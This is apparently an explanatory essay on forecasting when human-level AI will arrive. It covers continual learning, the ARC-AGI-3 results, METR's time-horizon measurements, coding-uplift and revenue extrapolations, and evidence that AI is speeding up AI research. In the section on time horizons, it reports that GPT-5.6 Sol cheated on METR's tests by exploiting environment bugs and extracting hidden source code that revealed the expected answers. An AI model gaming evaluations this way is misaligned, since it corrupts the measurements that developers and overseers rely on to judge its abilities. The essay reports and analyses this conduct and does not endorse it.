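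Google researchers have tried changing the networks themselves. Their Titans design adds a small memory module that updates its own weights when an input differs from what it predicted. In their later Nested Learning design, some weights change quickly and others slowly. A test model built this way outperformed standard networks on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion weights, and the tests didn't measure whether it could learn new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that such models probably just forget a little less.

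Other researchers are more optimistic. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that the problem might not be as difficult as it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects that simply scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thinks the field is "three or four or five" big papers away. Patel counts two years from the launch of GPT-4 to OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. If each paper took that long and built on the last, Karpathy's list would take six to ten years. This fits the title Patel gave their October 2025 interview, which put AGI a decade away. It would take much less time if different groups could write the papers at the same time.

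A problem's past difficulty is a poor guide to how soon it will be solved. Researchers first observed catastrophic forgetting more than 35 years ago. One crude rule estimates the chance that a problem will remain unsolved as past work divided by the sum of past and future work. If work is measured in years, catastrophic forgetting has a 22% chance of being solved in the next ten (1 − 35/45). But if research effort grows by 15% a year, the next ten years will include about three times as much work as all previous years combined, and the rule gives about 75%.

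Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, adds an argument based on AI companies' spending. They pay suppliers to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or a spreadsheet. He argues that this would be pointless if models could soon learn such things on the job, so either the spending is a waste or AGI isn't imminent. The argument is weaker than he suggests, because a company that expected a human-like learner in three years would still buy a practice environment that paid for itself in one.

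The dispute also depends on the threshold. In the ten-ability test, a system without long-term memory cannot score 100, so that definition requires continual learning. Economic thresholds may not require it. Patel thinks that if AI progress had stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had told him that, even without further progress, companies could collect data on each white-collar task and automate them all within five years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, is also less sceptical than Patel, and has said that language models stuck at about their current level would still have a transformational impact.

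### Learning from few examples

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". This criticism is different from the one about forgetting, because a model could remember every lesson and still need a thousand times as many as a person does.

The ARC-AGI-3 puzzles provide some evidence, because their scoring depends on how much experience a player needs. Each puzzle is a small grid game in which the player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and must work out the goal without instructions. Before the launch, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, expected AI to need many more moves than people even when it could finish a game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this guess was wrong. When the connecting software preserved its reasoning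 between moves, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

People still learned the games far more cheaply. Astra's run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game. The foundation paid human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus a $5 bonus for each success. The energy a person's brain uses during a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent at household electricity prices.

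Sutskever could also reply that Astra needed an enormous amount of training before it could learn a game in so few moves. That is true, but developers only have to train the system once, and an employer cares mostly about how quickly the finished system picks up a new task. The amount of training matters most in fields where there is little to train on. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, claims that reasoning models work only where their training already covers the subject and their answers can be checked exactly. Human reasoning doesn't seem to have either limit. If this is right, AI will stay slow to learn jobs in which nobody can say for certain whether the work was good.

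### Physical skill

Hans Moravec explained his paradox by how long each ability has been evolving. Natural selection has refined vision and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. People are therefore much better at catching a ball than at long division, so machines can match them at long division more easily. Ege Erdil, a co-author of the review of explosive growth, applied this explanation to forecasting in 2025. He counts acting sensibly in messy situations and pursuing a goal over long periods among the old and difficult abilities, so he expects AI to do advanced mathematics well before it can do ordinary jobs. He estimated that all remote work would be automated around 2045.

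Some of Astra's results fit this pattern. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98% on expert-level mathematics problems but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests AI on multi-step business tasks that involve several programs. Percentages from different tests aren't directly comparable, since each test's designers chose how hard to make it. Still, most office workers could presumably do many of the business tasks and none of the mathematics.

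The shortage of data makes things worse for robots. Mechanize, a company Erdil co-founded, has pointed out that nobody could have trained GPT-4 on the text available in 1980, however powerful their computers. Patel uses this comparison to explain why AI, with no large collection of recordings to learn from, was still bad at operating ordinary software in 2025. The comparison applies even more strongly to movement, since people have never had a reason to record the forces in their fingers while they fold laundry.

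But the paradox is a much better guide to the order in which abilities will arrive than to their dates. Recognising faces and understanding speech are also old abilities that people find effortless, and neural networks became good at both within about a decade. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't help settle the matter, because its designers made the games turn-based so that they wouldn't test reflexes. A forecaster can ignore physical skill when dating the ten-ability threshold, which excludes movement, but not when dating high-level machine intelligence, which requires every task.

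### Models of the world

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for over a decade, thinks language models lack something more basic, which he calls a world model. This is the knowledge people and animals use to predict what their actions will do. He argues that a system cannot learn a world model by predicting text. He wants to train systems on video instead, and to have them predict the general course of events rather than every detail of the next image.

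In a January 2022 interview, LeCun gave the example that when someone pushes a table, the things on it move too. He believed that no text explained this and that no successor to GPT-3, however large, would ever learn it from text. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly by 2023. LeCun could object that a correct sentence about a table isn't the same as knowing how a cup will slide, but he had chosen the example himself to show what models couldn't learn from text.

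Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence, since no text described the games. ARC Prize found that Astra kept compact notes on the rules of each game, the positions of objects and the exact order of its next moves. In a separate trial where it could write programs, it built a route-finder for a maze-like game, then added one program to predict where patrolling guards would go and another to check those predictions against what happened. That is a world model in LeCun's sense, at least for a game. But unlike a kitchen, the games follow fixed rules on a small grid.

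LeCun also estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has received about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, some 50 times as much as a large language model gets from its text. Yet people who are blind from birth grow up with normal intelligence, so a large quantity of visual data can't be essential. The comparison also conflicts with Sutskever's complaint that models need too many examples, because a child learns from far more bytes than a model does, though from far fewer words. A forecaster who lists both "needs too many examples" and "has seen too little of the world" may be describing one problem twice, and should not treat the two as independent.

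### A claimed proof that learning from data cannot work

Iris van Rooij and five co-authors go further than any list of missing abilities. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), they claim to prove that nobody can produce human-like cognition by learning from data in any practical amount of time. The argument has four premises:

1. Human behaviour forms a probability distribution over pairs of situations and suitable behaviours, and an engineer can draw error-free examples from it.
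2. To succeed, the engineer's learning method has to find a program of limited size that picks a suitable behaviour noticeably more often than a random choice would.
3. A method that always did this efficiently could also solve an NP-hard problem efficiently. The problem is to distinguish data that some short program predicts perfectly from data that no short program predicts better than chance.
4. No efficient method can solve NP-hard problems.

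NP-hard problems include many kinds of scheduling and route planning. The running time of every known exact method for solving them becomes impractically long as the problem grows. The last premise is unproven, but nearly all computer scientists believe it. The first two make the engineer's task easier than it is in practice, where data is limited and faulty and the system must do much better than chance. So if the argument works, it seems to rule out real AI projects by a wide margin.

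*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) locates the mistake between the first premise and the third. The distribution describes human behaviour in the introduction to van Rooij and her co-authors' paper, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The proof therefore shows only that some distributions are too hard to learn. Finding the shortest route through a set of towns is also NP-hard in general, but it is trivial if all the towns lie along one road. Data produced by a good cipher may be impossible to learn from, but the proof doesn't show that human behaviour is as hard to learn.

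To repair the argument, someone would have to define "human-like" mathematically and show that this particular distribution is hard to learn. They would also have to account for the built-in tendencies of each learning system, which make some patterns easier to find. The reply does not show that AGI is achievable, and it agrees with van Rooij and her co-authors that nobody has proved it inevitable.

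Existing systems also make the conclusion hard to believe. Language models predict people's next words far better than chance, which seems to meet the second premise's low standard for written behaviour. Children learn to behave like the people around them in a few years. They start with an evolved brain, but engineers don't start from nothing either.

### ARC-AGI-3 as a test of such lists

ARC-AGI-3 comes close to an experiment on this method, because its designers built it from tasks that people could do and AI could not. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report the ARC Prize Foundation wrote before the launch, described the benchmark as "easy for humans, hard for AI" and predicted that success would require new abilities in exploration, planning, memory, acquiring goals and alignment.

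The scoring heavily penalizes extra actions. A level's score is the ratio of the human baseline's number of actions to the AI's, squared, so an AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last a third. At the launch in March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5%. A model could get that score by matching the baseline's efficiency on the first level of one in every 13 five-level games and completing no other levels. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% by July, and Astra reached 62.7% in September under the same kind of conditions.

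Humans can solve 100% of the games because the foundation had ten people try each one and kept only those that at least two finished. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score only 48% on the public games. The games used for Astra's 62.7% are harder than the public ones, so the average person would presumably score lower on them. Astra may therefore have passed the average person even without any special software.

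Part of what looked like a missing ability was caused by the test software's settings. OpenAI noticed that the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Similar software raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with this software even with reasoning set to "none", far above its best result without the software. So for games that people finish in minutes, better memory required no new discovery. A forecaster who had listed this kind of memory as a deep obstacle would have been wrong, though these results don't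 show that Astra would remember the game a week later.

### Whether Astra acquired the ability or only passed the test

The foundation itself believes AI companies partly passed its two earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, without the ability they were meant to test. Both consist of static grid puzzles, each with a hidden rule. A company can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. It can repeat this millions of times, until little in the real test is unfamiliar. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model named the colours that ARC puzzles assign to each number, although nobody had told it the colour code or mentioned ARC.

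A much smaller system shows how far specialised training can go. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million weights that the company trained only on ARC data, in a little over four hours on a single chip. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark on which AI had made little progress from 2019 to 2024. The network presumably can't reason about anything else, and it scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2.

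The designers of ARC-AGI-3 tried to prevent this. They kept 110 of the 135 games private and gave them mostly different rules from the public ones. They also checked for pairs of games that were too similar, meaning that one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate programs. Memorising the public games would therefore not have helped Astra much. OpenAI could still have trained it on many invented games in the same style, and outsiders can't inspect its training data to find out.

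If Astra had acquired a general ability to master unfamiliar situations, we would expect it to do better at other tasks too. The evidence is mixed. Live Science reports that Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's index of general tests, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, and did worse than Sol on customer service and on reasoning about long documents. But after Artificial Analysis revised its index on 7 September, Astra shared first place. These tests also depend on knowledge and reliability, so a real gain in exploring and inferring rules might hardly affect them.

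Astra seems most likely to have acquired an ability, but a narrower one than the foundation's list suggested. It can work out the rules and goal of a small closed system from little experience, even if it has never seen that system before. The foundation calls this a major milestone but doesn't call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. A good further test would be to give the current version of Astra an unannounced benchmark in a completely different format. If its skill disappeared outside grid games, the critics who attribute the score to specialised preparation would be largely right.

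These results should make forecasters less confident in claiming that an item on a list needs a new idea and will therefore take many years. They are weaker evidence about how long any other item will take, because some abilities take much longer to test. A developer can run thousands of attempts at a 20-minute game in a day and see immediately what worked. Patel's test of learning on the job is whether an AI video editor understands his channel as well as a human would after six months, and a full trial takes six months however fast the AI is.

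## Judging the remaining distance from trends

A forecaster can measure how quickly AI is improving at some kind of work and extrapolate to the level that matters, instead of judging each missing ability separately. Many recent forecasts do this with the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in 2025 and keeps a public chart of the results.

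### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. (For some tasks METR has to rely on experts' estimates.) Each AI system then tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

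chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*).

*t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives an 80% success rate.

The two horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR gave the model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These values imply a *k* of about 0.58, which would put the 99% horizon at about seven seconds. That last figure is unreliable, and METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could badly distort the results. But the rough estimate still shows that an employer couldn't leave a "five-hour" model unsupervised for five hours.

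A model may consistently succeed at some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and consistently fail at others. On tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists rounded values for some of the leading models:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
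|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the trend might have sped up since 2024. Later estimates are shorter. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and that Lifland had cut his to 4.5.

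The recent trend depends heavily on a few noisy points. From o1 to Opus 4.6, the horizon in the table doubled every 3.4 months. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The lower end would give a doubling time of 4.8 months, and the upper end would give 2.1 months.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. When a model can solve nearly every task in a test, the test can't show how much harder the tasks would have to be before the model failed.

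Cheating made a measurement in June even less reliable. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Sol's horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours depending on how METR scored such attempts, and METR endorsed none of these figures.

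In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's summary, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI is still improving exponentially at some tasks, mainly those a computer can mark, but is weaker at tasks that require judgement.

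### From a trend to a date

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will be able to do a task that takes a person a month, or about 167 working hours. Assume that the 50% horizon was 16 hours in March 2026. A month is 10.4 times as long, which is 3.4 doublings. That would take about 14 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and about 24 months if it doubles every seven.

The success rate matters about as much as the doubling time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam, a technology writer, gives an 80% horizon of four hours for Mythos Preview. Starting from there takes two more doublings:

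| Target | Doublings needed | If doubling takes 4 months | If doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work, 50% success | 3.4 | Spring 2027 | Early 2028 |
| One month of work, 80% success | 5.4 | Around the end of 2027 | Spring 2029 |
| One year of work, 80% success | 9.0 | Early 2029 | Mid-2031 |

Nobody knows which row to use, because no experiment has settled what horizon an AI needs before it can replace a software engineer, let alone an educated adult. Kokotajlo forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder, meaning AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026, he lowered the 80% horizon he thought this required from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

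Any finite horizon might be too short for human-level AI. If human-level AI means AI that can do whatever people can, however long it takes them, its horizon is infinite, and a steady exponential trend never reaches it. But people probably fail more often at longer tasks too, and METR bases its task lengths only on people who succeeded. An expert tested the way METR tests AIs might therefore have a finite horizon, perhaps a fairly short one.

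Some forecasters expect the trend to speed up, because moving from week-long to month-long tasks may require less new skill than moving from minute-long to hour-long ones. An AI that can plan, notice its mistakes and recover from them may need little extra skill to keep going for longer. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The 80% horizon then reaches a year of work after about 25 months instead of 36. After 40 months it is infinite, since 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 and so on adds up to 40. If each doubling takes only 5% less time, the horizon becomes infinite after 80 months. A few noisy measurements can't distinguish a 10% reduction from a 5% one, so a long extrapolation depends mostly on the forecaster's assumptions.

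### Software as a sample of cognitive work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people for sharing the chart as if it showed that AI is about to replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR also warns against this reading. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can usually score. People at work rely on earlier conversations and their knowledge of the project, and they may have to find out what the client wants. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might finish it much faster.

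AI systems did worse on METR's messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. The November update tested judgement more directly by asking models to design new tests of AI, but METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, but with time horizons of different lengths. It expects horizons for all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If the range is three orders of magnitude, or about ten doublings, the slowest field could be three to six years behind the fastest at the rates above. High-level machine intelligence requires AI to be able to do every task, so forecasting its date requires the trend for the slowest field, which the software chart doesn't show.

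AI may not improve at the same rate in every kind of work. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check, which is also harder to train AI to do.

The chart also does not measure some of the abilities in the ten-ability definition. Most METR tasks take people less than a day, so a model can do well on them without remembering anything from last week. Clerk, which loses every correction overnight, could therefore have a long time horizon.

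The best reason to forecast from software tasks is that programming is a large part of AI research. If AI takes over programming at AI companies, those companies might be much faster at developing the abilities AI still lacks. This is why the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, forecasts the Automated Coder first and AI that matches top experts afterwards.

### Extrapolating the speed-up of programmers

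In August 2026 the group adopted a method that doesn't require choosing a time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. The simple version of the model needs three numbers, and these are Kokotajlo's median estimates:

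- AI currently makes programmers twice as fast, so uplift minus 1 is 1.
- Uplift minus 1 doubles every five months.
- An Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, so uplift minus 1 has to reach 19.

Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in May 2028. The group's more complicated model gives similar results. The three authors' overall medians, which also draw on other evidence, range from late 2027 to early 2030.

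Lifland and colleagues prefer this method because they are much less uncertain about the uplift an Automated Coder would provide than about its time horizon. Their full model gives an uplift of 32 instead of 20, but using 32 delays the date by only about four months.

There is less agreement on the current uplift. In April 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated on average that AI made them four times as productive. In a study of programmers reported in February, METR had measured speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thinks these figures are too low because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part, presumably to avoid giving it up for part of their work. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound.

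Each row of this table changes one of his assumptions and keeps the others:

| Assumption | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Uplift was 4 in April 2026 | May 2027 |
| Uplift was 1.2 in February 2026 | November 2028 |
| Uplift was 1.04 in February 2026 | November 2029 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |

The disagreement about current uplift therefore moves the date by two and a half years. That is a long time for someone planning a project, but short compared with the 69 years between the two dates in AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

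The estimate of the doubling time depends more on self-reports than the estimate of current uplift does. In Anthropic's surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which, taken literally, means that uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. The authors lengthen this to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was unusually good for its date, and Kokotajlo uses five months, partly out of respect for researchers who think growth is slower. They admit that employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argue that this affects the doubling time only if the exaggeration is growing. For example, if employees always report five times the true value of uplift minus 1, the calculated doubling time is still correct.

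But the exaggeration could well be growing. As AI gets cheaper to use, people give it jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as an extra chart or a tidier interface. Employees who count the hours these jobs would have taken by hand will report a rising uplift even if they aren't doing important work any faster. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, objected to the sample size and framing of a staff survey and noted that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

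OpenAI has asked its researchers a question closer to the definition of an Automated Coder. In a survey described in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep AI coding agents for three months. If a team's output is proportional to its size, 60 people with agents produce as much as 100 without them, an uplift of about 1.7. If larger teams are less productive per person, the uplift is lower. An uplift of 20 would correspond to giving up 95% of the team. The median answer is a guess about a hypothetical trade, but it supports Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 better than Anthropic's 4. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a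 2024 model. But that choice gives up only one engineer, while the Automated Coder's definition involves losing all of them.

### Revenue as a third measure

Lifland and colleagues also extrapolate AI companies' revenue. Because customers have to pay for AI, revenue is harder to exaggerate than a survey answer and harder to train for than a benchmark. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- or fourfold, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic became a larger share of the total.

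Revenue is an economic measure, so using it to forecast ability has most of the problems of a profit threshold. Revenue can also rise just because firms get used to existing models, though Todd thinks competition makes it more likely to understate AI's value than overstate it. A forecaster still has to decide how much revenue corresponds to an Automated Coder.

The trend also can't continue for long. Three more tenfold increases from $100 billion a year would bring revenue to $100 trillion, close to gross world product. Before then, either growth will slow or AI will have met almost any economic threshold.

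All three methods give similar dates for the Automated Coder, which surprised and slightly reassured the authors. The agreement is weak evidence, because the same three people chose the required horizon, uplift and revenue, and each choice involves a lot of judgement.

### When progress would sustain itself

All these extrapolations could underestimate the pace of progress if AI speeds up AI research. A constant doubling of research speed would make progress faster, but progress would keep accelerating only if each improvement in AI sped up research enough to bring the next one sooner.

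Suppose AI systems do all the research, on a fixed number of chips. Whenever they become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But new ideas also get harder to find. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress keeps accelerating if *r* is above 1. If the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, the later ones take:

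| *r* | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

With *r* at 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months, so the model must stop applying before then. With *r* at 0.5, fully automated research would still slow down unless companies kept adding chips.

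Nobody has measured *r* well, and the model leaves out two obstacles. AI systems that do research run on the same chips as their experiments, so running more of them leaves less computation for testing their ideas. And until AI can do *all* the research, the remaining human work limits the speed-up, as bottleneck tasks do in the wider economy. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argues that if other work is a strict bottleneck, speeding up coding can increase even the amount of code a company writes only up to a limit. If the other work took half of everybody's time before AI, the company can at most double its code output.

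METR has tried to measure how much AI can contribute to research without human help. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors spend about $2,500 worth of work on each 1% gain in speed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 a run and looked for the largest budget at which each model achieves more per dollar than people do. That budget ranged from $0 to $3,300. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. These models could replace people only in the cheapest part of the search for improvements, though stronger models have come out since.

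### Evidence from Anthropic

People and AI together may already be speeding up research considerably. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that Anthropic had not achieved this speedup by scaling up training computation more quickly.

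METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, as Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) also reports. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without the extra help from AI, so that help made progress about 1.6 times as fast.

Employees gave a far higher figure in informal polls in October, estimating that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered this very weak evidence. The two figures could both be right, since a 12-fold speed-up of just over half of the work, with no change to the rest, would only double the overall pace. But with 12 as its input, the uplift model predicts an Automated Coder about four months after the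 polls, in early 2027.

Ajeya Cotra thinks the findings are alarming. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she compares them with a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company meets this threshold when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible reason for the speedup. Cotra believes Anthropic has already crossed it, and says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

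Whether it will compound is uncertain. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further caveats from METR. The index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier growth rate may have been unusually low. The second caveat also affects Cotra's claim, since the threshold depends on the *fastest* earlier rate.

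Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that "it’s hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up research.

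Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. He thinks the newer, unreleased internal models rule out that reading. Naam suggests that Anthropic progressed quickly partly because it was catching up with its competitors, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training computation doesn't fully rebut their explanation, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

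### Evidence from OpenAI, and Naam's objection

OpenAI's figures look less dramatic. A Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that OpenAI's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models have improved by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only 17% faster, although by October its researchers were each running the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays every day, 11 times as much as in May. OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report, from September 2026, warned that overall progress probably wouldn't rise as fast as such measures, because AI research has many possible bottlenecks. Researchers still credit people with nearly all the central ideas behind OpenAI's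 recent models.

The company also tracks how often agents finish research tasks on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In one breakdown, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing code to run finished models.

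Naam thinks data like these show that the time-horizon chart is not a reliable guide to real work. He calculates that the 80% horizon for actual tasks at AI companies is about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, even after he adjusts OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than one would predict from those benchmarks.

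Some of the gap comes from who was timed on the tasks. Naam notes that an expert in the relevant field may be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers METR timed. If experts are ten times as fast, the remaining gap is three- or fourfold. And if horizons for real work doubled every four months, even a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of only 20 months. Naam's claim that growth is slow is therefore a stronger objection than his claim about the current level.

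OpenAI's percentages allow a rough check. Fitting METR's type of curve to the two groups of tasks, with typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 50% of the time grew almost as fast as one would expect from METR's chart, but the length they complete 80% of the time hardly grew, as Naam says. The curve of success rate against task length became flatter: agents now succeed at many more long tasks but still fail at a fair number of short ones. This calculation uses only four percentages, and the 80% lengths are far shorter than the shortest tasks in the data. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, which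 could distort the trend in either direction.

The 50% trend is more relevant where someone can easily check the result and try again, as researchers often can with code. Naam's objection can therefore be weaker against a forecast of faster AI research than against a forecast that AI will soon replace office workers, because their employers would have to find and correct the AI's failures.

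## Which evidence should move an estimate

Once forecasters have a date, they have to decide how far each new result should move it. Bayes' rule supplies the arithmetic. For two rival hypotheses,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the observation is if the first hypothesis is true than if the second is.

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster gives even odds to only two possibilities, that AI with all of an adult's cognitive abilities arrives by the end of 2030 or that it arrives after 2045. Over the next two years, world GDP grows at its usual rate. She thinks this was 99% likely if AI arrives late and still 90% likely if it arrives early, because even then firms would barely have started to use the systems that come just before human-level AI. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, so her probability of early arrival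 falls from 50% to about 48%.

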